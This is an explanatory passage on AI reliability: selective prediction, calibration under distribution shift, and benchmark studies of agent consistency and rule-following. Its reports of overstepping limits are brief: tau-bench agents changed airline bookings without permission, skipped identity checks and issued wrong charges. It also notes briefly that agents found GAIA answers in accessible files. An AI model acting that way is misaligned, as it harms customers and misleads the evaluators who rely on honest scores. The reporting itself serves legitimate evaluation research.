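Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every case. G_ans is the net gain in right answers from any further training, as a share of answered cases. G_dis is the share of declined cases that the original model would have got wrong. For the scans at 90% coverage, the formula gives 0.082/0.9 − 0 − (0.1/0.9) × 0.4 = 0.047, as in the table.

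Zhang and colleagues used the formula to study TruthRL, a method that trains a language model to decline questions. TruthRL had a lower risk than a confidence threshold applied to the original model. But with a strong confidence score, the threshold identified wrong answers just as well (G_dis was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL). TruthRL's remaining advantage came from more accurate answers. A developer can therefore train a model for accuracy and add the threshold afterwards, which lets one customer choose 60% coverage and another 90%.

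### How a threshold gets its guarantee

To set a threshold, a developer runs the model on labelled calibration cases that were not used in training. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the errors among the answered cases and computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound. A threshold passes if the bound is within the agreed limit.

Suppose the 1,000 scans are the calibration cases and the error limit is 5%. With 12 errors in 600 answers, the 95% upper bound is about 3.2%, so answering only the clear scans passes. With 42 errors in 900, the observed rate is 4.7% but the bound is about 6.0%, so adding the less clear scans fails. The gap between the observed rate and the bound is wider in small samples. At a limit of 10%, a threshold needs at least 29 answered calibration cases to pass, even if the model gets every one right.

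If a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, that threshold is more likely to have passed by luck. To avoid this, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a procedure called Learn-then-Test in *SHIFT-JEV*. They propose thresholds using half of the calibration data, then test them on the other half from the strictest to the most permissive, stopping at the first failure. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that another method, conformal risk control, limits the expected loss instead of giving a limit that holds with high probability.

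Both methods need the calibration cases and the future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Using the model in a new environment usually breaks this condition.

### When the mix of cases changes

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how much a modest shift can matter. They set thresholds for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a test of school science questions, with a limit of 10% error at 95% confidence. They repeated the experiment on 500 random data splits.

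Even with the same mix of questions in calibration and testing, the error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of the trials, more than the guaranteed maximum of 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets, of about 586 questions. Their procedure also checks 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, even if an earlier one failed, and the test halves are small enough to add noise.

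They then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. The average error rate was still only 9.9%, but it exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Part of this increase comes from defining hard questions as those the model itself was unsure about. When they used a different model's confidence to define difficulty, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced violations to zero in 500 trials. If each group stays within the limit, so does any mixture of the groups. This works only if the system can tell which group a question belongs to and if the questions within each group stay much the same.

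Changing the prompt can cause a larger problem. When Salem and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate on answered questions was 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating the threshold with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

Nobody can guarantee an error limit for a shift about which nothing is known, so Saeed and colleagues counted failures instead. They calibrated thresholds for models that choose from a list of options, then tested them in nine changed environments, with three training runs each. Some environments had unfamiliar topics, and others had reworded or additional options. If the guarantee of a 10% error limit at 90% confidence carried over, at most about three of the 27 tests should fail. For the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, 15 tests failed when the confidence score was the probability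 of the chosen option, and 5 failed when the score was trained to predict errors. For Qwen3-4B, 5 and 3 tests failed, respectively. The tests share questions, so these counts are only a rough guide.

A system can also avoid violations by answering almost nothing. With a 5% limit, the full SHIFT-JEV system had no violations on the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, because it declined every question in the changed environments. Better thresholds would not have helped much in the hardest environments, which involved bank customers' messages and financial tweets. There, 30–60% of the model's answers were wrong even among the 5% with the highest confidence.

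### Requiring a minimum coverage

A company that wants to automate most of its customer service needs a limit on errors and a minimum share of answered questions. It may be impossible to meet both. In the scan example, the model can answer all 900 clear and less clear scans and eight of the poor ones before its expected error rate passes 5%, so it cannot reach 95% coverage within that limit at any threshold.

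*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a developer can certify that a model meets both demands, on error rate and on coverage, after a covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs has changed. The developer has labelled cases from the old environment, which help to bound the error rate, and unlabelled cases from the new one, which show how many questions the model would answer. Halving the gap between the required coverage and the highest achievable coverage takes roughly four times as much data of both kinds.

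The developer also has to know how the mix of cases has changed. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on how much more common each kind of case has become, no procedure can in general certify that both demands are met, however much data it has. Certification becomes possible if the developer can divide the cases into groups in advance and assume that only the sizes of the groups change.

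Even then, the procedure rarely issues a certificate. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates when given the exact shift and only 8 when it had to estimate the shift from data. None of these certificates was wrong. In a test on real data, the procedure was calibrated on questions about Wikipedia articles and used on questions about news stories, and it issued no certificate. Withholding a certificate protects the company from making a false promise, but the company still has to find another way to answer its customers.

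### A promise over more environments

Sometimes a developer wants to promise that the error rate will stay below a limit in every environment on a list. Let H be a fixed class of predictors and E the list. The best promise anyone can make is the lowest achievable worst-case risk,

V(E) = min over h in H of max over e in E of R_e(h).

If E′ contains E and some further environments, every predictor's worst case over E′ is at least as bad as its worst case over E. The minimum over predictors therefore can't fall, so V(E′) ≥ V(E).

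The two invented models used earlier to compare breadth illustrate this. Model A's error rates are 2% at the city hospital, 4% at the suburban hospital, 12% at the rural hospital and 30% at the mobile clinic. Model B's error rates at the same four sites are 11%, 9%, 8% and 8%.

| Environments in the promise | A's worst case | B's worst case | Best promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and suburban | 4% | 11% | 4% |
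| City, suburban and rural | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| All four | 30% | 11% | 11% |

Adding the rural hospital weakens the best promise from a 4% error rate to 11%. It also makes B the better choice, so if one model has to serve everyone, the city's patients now face an 11% error rate instead of 2%. Adding the mobile clinic doesn't weaken the promise further, because B already does well there. In general, the promise stays the same if a predictor that was best for the old list does no worse in any new environment than in its worst old one. Enlarging H can also offset the increase in error. For example, a system that uses A at the first two sites and B at the others has a worst case of 8%.

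This proof compares the best predictors in the class and assumes that the developer can find them. In practice, a training algorithm has to find one from limited data, and data from the added environments may help it do so.

The earlier portable scanner example shows both effects. If the promise covers only hospital A, the scanner rule allows an error limit of 10%. If it also covers hospital B, the shadow rule is the better choice and the limit rises to 15%. But an algorithm trained only on A's data picks the scanner rule, which is wrong half the time at B. Adding an equal amount of B's data makes the algorithm pick the shadow rule, which cuts the worst-case error rate from 50% to 15%.

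Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and science questions, but not on bank customers' requests. The model then identified what bank customers wanted only 20.4% of the time, no better than before fine-tuning. The study that Saeed's team was reproducing had included such requests in its training data and reported 54.9%. On six other tests, the average was 59.6% without the requests and 58.3% with them. The studies differ in other ways too, but it is hard to explain a gain of more than 30 points on bank requests without the added data, and scores on the other tests fell little, if at all.

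Proving that a promise holds everywhere also takes more evidence as the list grows. If a developer checks 50 groups at 95% confidence each, some are likely to pass by luck. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of groups. With a 10% error limit, an error-free group then needs these numbers of answered cases:

| Groups in the promise | Allowed chance of error per group | Answered cases needed per group |
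|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 |
| 5 | 1% | 44 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 66 |

The number of cases needed per group grows slowly as groups are added, but 50 groups need 3,300 cases in all. In one of Salem and colleagues' experiments, correcting for five overlapping groups lowered coverage from 58.4% to 47.8%. There were no violations with or without the correction, so the extra certainty brought no visible benefit on that test.

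### Two tasks, one parameter

Performance can get worse even in the original environment if a shared model has to compromise. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. Its loss is θ² in environment 1, where the best value is 0, and (θ − 2)² in environment 2, where the best value is 2. If both environments count equally, training minimises

½θ² + ½(θ − 2)²,

which gives θ = 1 and a loss of 1 in each environment. Two separate models would have no loss at all.

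The compromise causes more loss in whichever environment has less weight. If environment 1 supplies 90% of the training data, the best value is θ = 0.2, with a loss of 0.04 in environment 1 and 3.24 in environment 2. More data in the same proportions would not help, because θ is already at its best value for those proportions.

Now suppose the input includes a marker z that is 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. A model that can use the setting a + bz learns a = 0 and b = 2 and has no loss in either environment. The conflict disappears if the input reveals the environment and the model has enough capacity, here a second parameter, to treat the two differently. Salem and colleagues' separate thresholds work the same way, since a single threshold has to be too permissive for hard questions and too strict for easy ones. But as in the scanner example, a model that can identify the hospital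 can also keep a separate shortcut for each one.

Conflicts like this are one cause of negative transfer. They may explain why the mammography model did worse on its home dataset after its developers added outside data. Differences in scanners, patients or labels could have moved its parameters away from the values that suited the home images.

Fine-tuning on a new task can do more damage than training on both tasks together, because nothing in the new training penalizes errors on the old task. If the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and trains only on environment 2, it ends at θ = 2, and its loss in environment 1 rises from 0 to 4. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a similar result for language models. Under certain assumptions about the structure of the tasks, fine-tuning on one task reduces performance on another more when the two differ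 more in how the parts of their outputs depend on one another. A common remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training data. Saeed and colleagues found that much of the accuracy gain from their method of updating models came from replay.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured how robustness changes during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images, using seven methods on six datasets, which gave 231 models. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on ordinary images and on either images that an attacker had altered or images in a different style.

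The attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, a change people cannot see. On Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, several of the methods reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary images within 1,000 training steps. Their accuracy on altered images rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have kept training and lost more than half of the accuracy on altered images.

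A simple calculation in the spirit of Li and colleagues' explanation shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 10,000 features, each only slightly more likely to point to the right class than the wrong one, with a mean of η in favour of the right class and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all N = 10,000 features gives 99% accuracy if η√N is about 2.33, so η need only be 0.023. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.047 in the wrong direction reverses the average, and the model is wrong 99% of the time. Using these weak features therefore improves accuracy on ordinary images but reduces it on altered ones. Because the alteration is invisible, the model has little chance to treat the two kinds of image differently.

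The size of the loss depended on the task and the method. It was small on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes were all in the pretraining data, and large on a dataset of 200 bird species that differ only in fine details. Updating all the parameters, or only the final layer, generally gave a worse balance than updating a small set of parameters throughout the network. But the better methods sometimes differed very little. On Caltech256, the two best scored 0.34 and 0.33 on Li and colleagues' combined measure.

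Changes of style produced no such conflict. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs and sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. The best figures averaged 73% when all the parameters could change and 61% when only the final layer could. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs much the same features to recognise an object in any style, so learning them for one style helps with the others.

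These experiments used one medium-sized network that had not been trained to resist attacks, so the figures may not apply to other models. Li and colleagues also measured the two kinds of robustness on different datasets, so part of the contrast may come from the data.

### When the input leaves something out

Even a model with unlimited capacity and data can't give a right answer that depends on information it doesn't have. Majumdar expresses this limit as a "reliability ceiling",

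R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

where X is the input and Y the correct output. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the input. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The ceiling is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the input can resolve.

A model computes its answer from the input X, possibly with some random choices unrelated to the correct output Y. This processing can lose information about Y but can't add any, so the answer contains at most I(X;Y) bits about Y. This limit holds for any architecture and any amount of training.

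The Swiss and German school grades are a small example. Suppose every pupil averages either 1.5 or 5.5, and half the pupils in each country need extra help. In Switzerland, the pupils with 1.5 need it, and in Germany the pupils with 5.5 do.

| Pupils the model serves | Ceiling R* | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All Swiss | 1 | 100% |
| 90% Swiss, 10% German | 0.53 | 90% |
| 50% Swiss, 50% German | 0 | 50% |
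| 50% Swiss, 50% German, country stated | 1 | 100% |

Adding German pupils lowers the ceiling because the grade alone no longer determines whether a pupil needs help. In the second row, the uncertainty about that is 1 bit. Knowing the grade reduces it to 0.47 bits, so R* is 0.53. The ceiling is not a limit on accuracy, since the best model in the same row is right 90% of the time.

Selective prediction doesn't help here because the prediction is equally uncertain for every pupil, so there are no easier cases to keep. Stating the country in the input solves the problem. Restricting the model to Swiss schools, for instance through an operational design domain, also works because the country is then the same for everyone. A narrower scope can therefore reduce the information the input needs. For example, a system for every hospital needs each hospital's units, abbreviations and labelling rules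 in its input, but a system for one hospital doesn't.

Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a resolvable part and a subjective part. More context could close the resolvable part, as when a doctor orders another test to settle a diagnosis. Nothing can close the subjective part, because questions such as which of two poems is better have no fixed right answer. Consistent with this, the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while top scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks where progress has stalled. This is weak evidence, since unreliable grading could also hold writing scores down.

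Majumdar also says that looking up documents raises the ceiling for factual questions. This is true if the answer depends on something outside the question, such as today's date. But the question "What is the capital of Australia?" determines its own answer, so its ceiling is 1 whether or not a particular model knows the fact. Looking up the answer helps the model reach that ceiling but doesn't raise it.

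### Valid outputs and varied outputs

Many tasks have more than one right answer, and a developer may want a model that can produce all of them. Theorists of language generation call this "breadth". It refers to the variety of a model's outputs, whereas scope is the range of environments in which the model works. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that can write every possible limerick but nothing else has great variety and a narrow scope.

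In this theory, a language is an infinite set of valid strings. An algorithm is given a list of candidate languages but not told which one is correct. It receives only valid examples and has to produce new valid strings. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of candidates, some algorithm will eventually produce only new valid strings. Their algorithm does this by restricting its output more and more, and it may end up producing a negligible share of the language.

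*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most interesting collections of languages, no algorithm can eventually produce every unseen valid string and nothing else. The result covers any model that generates text one token at a time, as current language models do.

Suppose that either every whole number is a valid ticket number or all but one are. A program that generates ticket numbers has seen a million valid tickets, and the smallest number missing from them is 412. This number may be invalid, or it may just not have come up yet. If the program includes 412 among its outputs, it may produce an invalid ticket. If it always leaves out the smallest missing number, it will eventually stop making mistakes, but when every number is valid, it will always leave out one it could have used.

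Leaving out one number is a trivial loss, but for other collections the loss can be large, depending on the measure. One measure ranks all the strings in a language and takes the share of the top n that the algorithm ever produces, as n grows. An algorithm can always reach a half by this measure, which is the best possible in general. It can miss the other half because it produces one new string for each example it sees, and those strings may appear as examples before it produces them. Avoiding errors doesn't cause this loss, so *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) regards validity and breadth as compatible by this measure.

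A model can cover a good share of a language overall and still leave large gaps, such as a topic it never writes about. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. By this stricter measure, the best achievable share can be anything from zero to a half, depending on the collection of candidate languages. If the strings lie along a line, one algorithm can achieve the best possible share for every candidate. If they vary in two or more dimensions, doing as well as possible for one candidate may mean doing worse for another, as with the one-parameter model that has to serve two environments. The designer then has to decide which candidates matter most.

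Allowing an algorithm to make some errors doesn't always let it produce more varied output. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let an algorithm keep making mistakes forever, as long as they stay below a given share of its outputs. For some collections too large to list, this makes generation possible when it otherwise would not be. But they also construct a collection for which an algorithm that eventually stops making errors can produce only a negligible share of the language, and allowing errors at any rate, however high, doesn't let it produce more.

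Kalavasis and colleagues found that examples of invalid strings offer a more promising remedy. If the ticket program gets examples of invalid numbers as well as valid ones, it can treat every number as valid until an example shows otherwise. It will then eventually produce all the valid tickets and no others. The same holds for any list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore suggest that when developers mark some of a language model's outputs as wrong after pretraining, this feedback may reduce made-up answers without making the model repetitive.

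## Have broader and more capable AI systems become more reliable?

AI systems solve far more tasks than they did in 2024, but their reliability has improved unevenly. Newer models break fewer rules and their stated confidence is more realistic, but many still give different results when someone repeats or rewords a request. It is hard to tell whether breadth affects reliability, because newer models tend to be both broader and more capable.

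### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and the reformatting of data such as dates. The larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, got more answers right. But they declined fewer questions and gave wrong answers to many that the older models would have avoided. They still made mistakes on easy questions, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty.

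"Less reliable" doesn't mean less accurate here, as these invented figures for 100 questions show.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 15 | 45 | 27% |
| Newer model | 65 | 30 | 5 | 32% |

The newer model is right more often, but its selective risk is higher. It gives 25 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a right one.

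Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from four newer models to show that the problems had persisted. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini reasoned for between 50 and more than 140 seconds, then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the problems, so we can't tell from them how common such failures were.

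### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) carried out a much more systematic test in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They studied agents, here meaning deployed systems in which a language model uses tools such as web browsers and databases. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics.

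| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a Brier score that combines the two |
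| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how serious its violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to May 2026. The first, GAIA, was a set of 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service, changing bookings and paying refunds under the airline's policies. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

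Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where developers allowed it, the researchers switched off the random sampling of words. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

An earlier version from February 2026 covered 14 models released over 18 months. In those tests, agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers in an accessible file or on websites that hosted the questions. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers cut off access to both before producing the final results.

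### Small gains on an awkward scale

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. They found that the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years but barely rose on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

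The table shows GAIA results from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for five of the 15 agents. The agent with 62.8% accuracy uses GPT-5.5.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Telling successes from failures | Accuracy kept after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
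| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

By this measure, an agent that solved a quarter of the questions was almost as reliable as one that solved more than three-quarters. So accuracy doesn't determine reliability, but across all 15 agents the two are correlated, at about 0.76 on GAIA and 0.92 when the scores are averaged over both benchmarks.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on comparing two different scales. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it had little room to rise. The contrast is smaller when we measure how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent's shortfall in reliability is 58% smaller than the least reliable agent's (0.13 against 0.31), and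 its failure rate is 70% lower (25% against 83%).

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *New Paper*, a post about the February version, that a straight-line projection of the trend would give perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering as a separate problem if accuracy were high enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put the accuracy needed between 99.9% and 99.999%.

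### The formula for outcome consistency

Outcome consistency should measure whether an agent succeeds or fails in the same way each time it attempts a task. In the February version, whose formula Princeton's *Methodology* page also gives, the score for a task was

C = 1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance of the outcomes. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

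For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the sample variance over K runs is K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, the fraction is therefore 1.25 and C is −0.25 for every task with mixed outcomes. The software raised negative scores to 0, so these tasks scored 0. If all five runs agree, the variance is 0 and C is 1. The average score over all tasks was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

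Several readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses C = (2p̂ − 1)² instead.

| Successes in five runs | February formula | After raising negatives to 0 | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |

The share of unanimous tasks is still useful, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would be unanimous on about 59% of tasks after five runs and 12% after twenty. The February scores ranged from 30% to 75%. The final scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over both benchmarks, though the set of models also changed. On the final scale, an agent would score 0.84 if a quarter of its tasks split four to one and the rest were unanimous.

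The corrected metric still depends on accuracy. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency is at least (2a − 1)². For the agent that solved 12.9% of the GAIA questions, that minimum is 0.55. Its actual consistency was 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent's, largely because it failed nearly every question on every attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues found, surprisingly, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. That may be true, but some small models may look consistent because they fail the harder tasks every time.

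### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A well-calibrated agent may not be able to predict which tasks it will fail. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report AUC, which measures how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures.

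Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, models' ability to tell their successes from their failures did not improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The three most accurate agents on GAIA have a higher average calibration score than the three least accurate (0.78 against 0.52), but a lower average AUC, which measures how well they tell successes from failures (0.64 against 0.74). This may be partly because a weak agent fails in obvious ways, such as never finding the right web page, while a strong agent's remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

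On τ-bench, recent models' confidence has generally become better at separating successes from failures, but from a very low starting point. For most agents, accepting only the highest-confidence results would have been little better than picking results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than that. These figures are noisy, because an agent that solves 80% of the 26 tasks fails only about five.

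The predictability score that counts towards overall reliability hides this distinction. It is the Brier score, subtracted from 1:

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always says 80% scores 0.84. Another agent with 80% accuracy might say 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, which also gives 0.84. Its user could accept only results with at least 95% confidence and avoid every error. A better predictability score therefore doesn't show that agents have become better at recognising their own failures.

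### Rewording, broken tools and broken rules

To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos but the same meaning. On GAIA, agents kept 66% to 100% of their original accuracy. The latest models generally did somewhat better than older ones. Rewording lowered accuracy less on τ-bench, where an agent has few possible actions and so fewer ways to go wrong after a misunderstanding.

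Most agents lost little accuracy when their tools failed. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical faults but not with rewording. However, the fault test was milder than its 20% rate of disrupted tool calls suggests. According to the published code, the test software itself retried each disrupted call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of all calls would return a lasting error to the agent. An agent that made 20 calls would meet at least one such error about a third of the time, whereas the rewording affected every task.

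Other evidence confirms that small changes to a prompt can affect performance. Leading models score close to the maximum on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harder version called IFEval++, which adds "cousin prompts" that ask for similar things with slight differences in wording, context or task. The performance of the 46 models they tested fell by up to 61.8%.

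That figure is the largest drop, not a typical one. Requiring a model to handle every variant can also cause a large drop, even if no variant is harder than the original. If a model has an independent 95% chance of handling each of ten variants, it will handle all ten only about 60% of the time. A company whose customers phrase the same request in ten different ways still needs to know how often the model handles all of them.

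The models improved most clearly at following rules. On τ-bench, the newest models were much less likely to change a booking without permission, skip an identity check or charge the wrong amount. Averaged over both benchmarks, the share of tasks completed without a violation ranged from 67% to 99%. Every agent scored at least 98% on GAIA, so the worst agent must have broken a rule in about two-thirds of its τ-bench tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

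These results provide little evidence about rare disasters. Each agent made 130 attempts, five at each of 26 tasks. Even if all the attempts were independent and none involved a serious violation, the true rate of serious violations could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Aviation, one of the fields the researchers took as a model, aims for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

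### Longer reasoning and less coherent errors

Repeated runs can also show what kind of mistake a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance, and incoherence = variance / error.

A model that recommends the same wrong dose every time has an incoherence of 0, while a model whose answers scatter around the right dose but average out to it has an incoherence of 1. This matters for safety because a very capable system might fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by making erratic mistakes.

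Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models available in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder problems need more reasoning, which could explain part of this but not all of it, because incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than its own median on the same problem. Extra length may be a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. When the researchers deliberately gave models more room to reason, the models' errors became slightly more coherent.

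The incoherence of errors did not vary consistently with model size. Larger language models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but equally or more incoherent on hard ones. In an artificial task where small networks learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error, so a more incoherent model isn't necessarily less reliable. Suppose every attempt is either right or wrong, and a model has the same chance p of being right on every question. Then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p, so incoherence equals p.

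| Chance of a right answer | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The second model makes fewer errors, varies less and is more consistent by Rabanser and colleagues' corrected measure, yet it is far more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues say they are interested in what the errors look like, not how many there are. For someone choosing a model, the total error and the variance are more useful than incoherence, which is the ratio of variance to total error.

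Combining several answers reduces variance, so it works well against erratic mistakes but doesn't fix consistent ones. It is also impractical for many agents, because actions such as paying an airline refund can't be repeated and averaged.

### Separating breadth from capability

None of these studies measures the effect of breadth. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 general-purpose models and no narrow ones. Newer models differ from older ones in training data, training methods and capability as well as in the range of tasks they can do, so any of these could cause a change in reliability from one generation to the next.

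Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, where the questions are much more varied. This gap can't show how much variety affects reliability, because the benchmarks also differ in their tools, scoring methods and difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structure may make consistent behaviour easier.

Outside the laboratory too, harder tasks can hide gains in reliability, because people give more capable systems harder work. A company might move its agent from simple refunds to complicated itineraries and see as many failures as before, even though the agent has become much more reliable at refunds.

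Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the model. To isolate the effect of breadth, a researcher could train four copies of one pretrained model on airline customer service, and also train two of them on seven other kinds of work, such as banking and hotel bookings.

| Copy | Airline examples | Examples of other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
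| Narrow, small | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Narrow, large | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Broad, small | 625 | 4,375 | 5,000 |
| Broad, large | 5,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |

The researcher would then test every copy on the same new airline tasks, which keeps difficulty fixed. ADeLe's ratings could help the researcher choose other work about as demanding as the airline tasks.

The broad, large copy was trained on as many airline examples as the narrow, small one. If it is less consistent than that copy on airline tasks, training on other tasks probably interfered with what it learned about airlines. If it is more consistent than the narrow, small copy but less so than the narrow, large one, training on other tasks helped, but more airline examples would have helped more. The gap between the two large copies would then come from dividing limited data among tasks, not from interference. Comparing the two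 small copies shows how large that gap is when there is little data to divide.

Because several of the reliability metrics depend on accuracy, the researcher should also compare the copies at training checkpoints where they were equally accurate on airline tasks. Repeating the experiment with a larger pretrained model would show whether extra capacity removes the interference, as it did in the example of two tasks sharing one parameter.

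The experiment would need many more than 26 tasks. Suppose consistency varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two copies. That takes about 560 tasks if the copies' scores are unrelated, and fewer if the copies tend to score low on the same ones. Each copy also needs several training runs with different random numbers.

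All of this concerns the breadth of a trained model. To test how the breadth of a deployed system affects its reliability, the researcher could send the same airline requests to the same model twice, once with only the airline's tools and once with the tools for all eight kinds of work. If the extra tools made it less reliable, its developer could fix the problem by removing them, without retraining the model.
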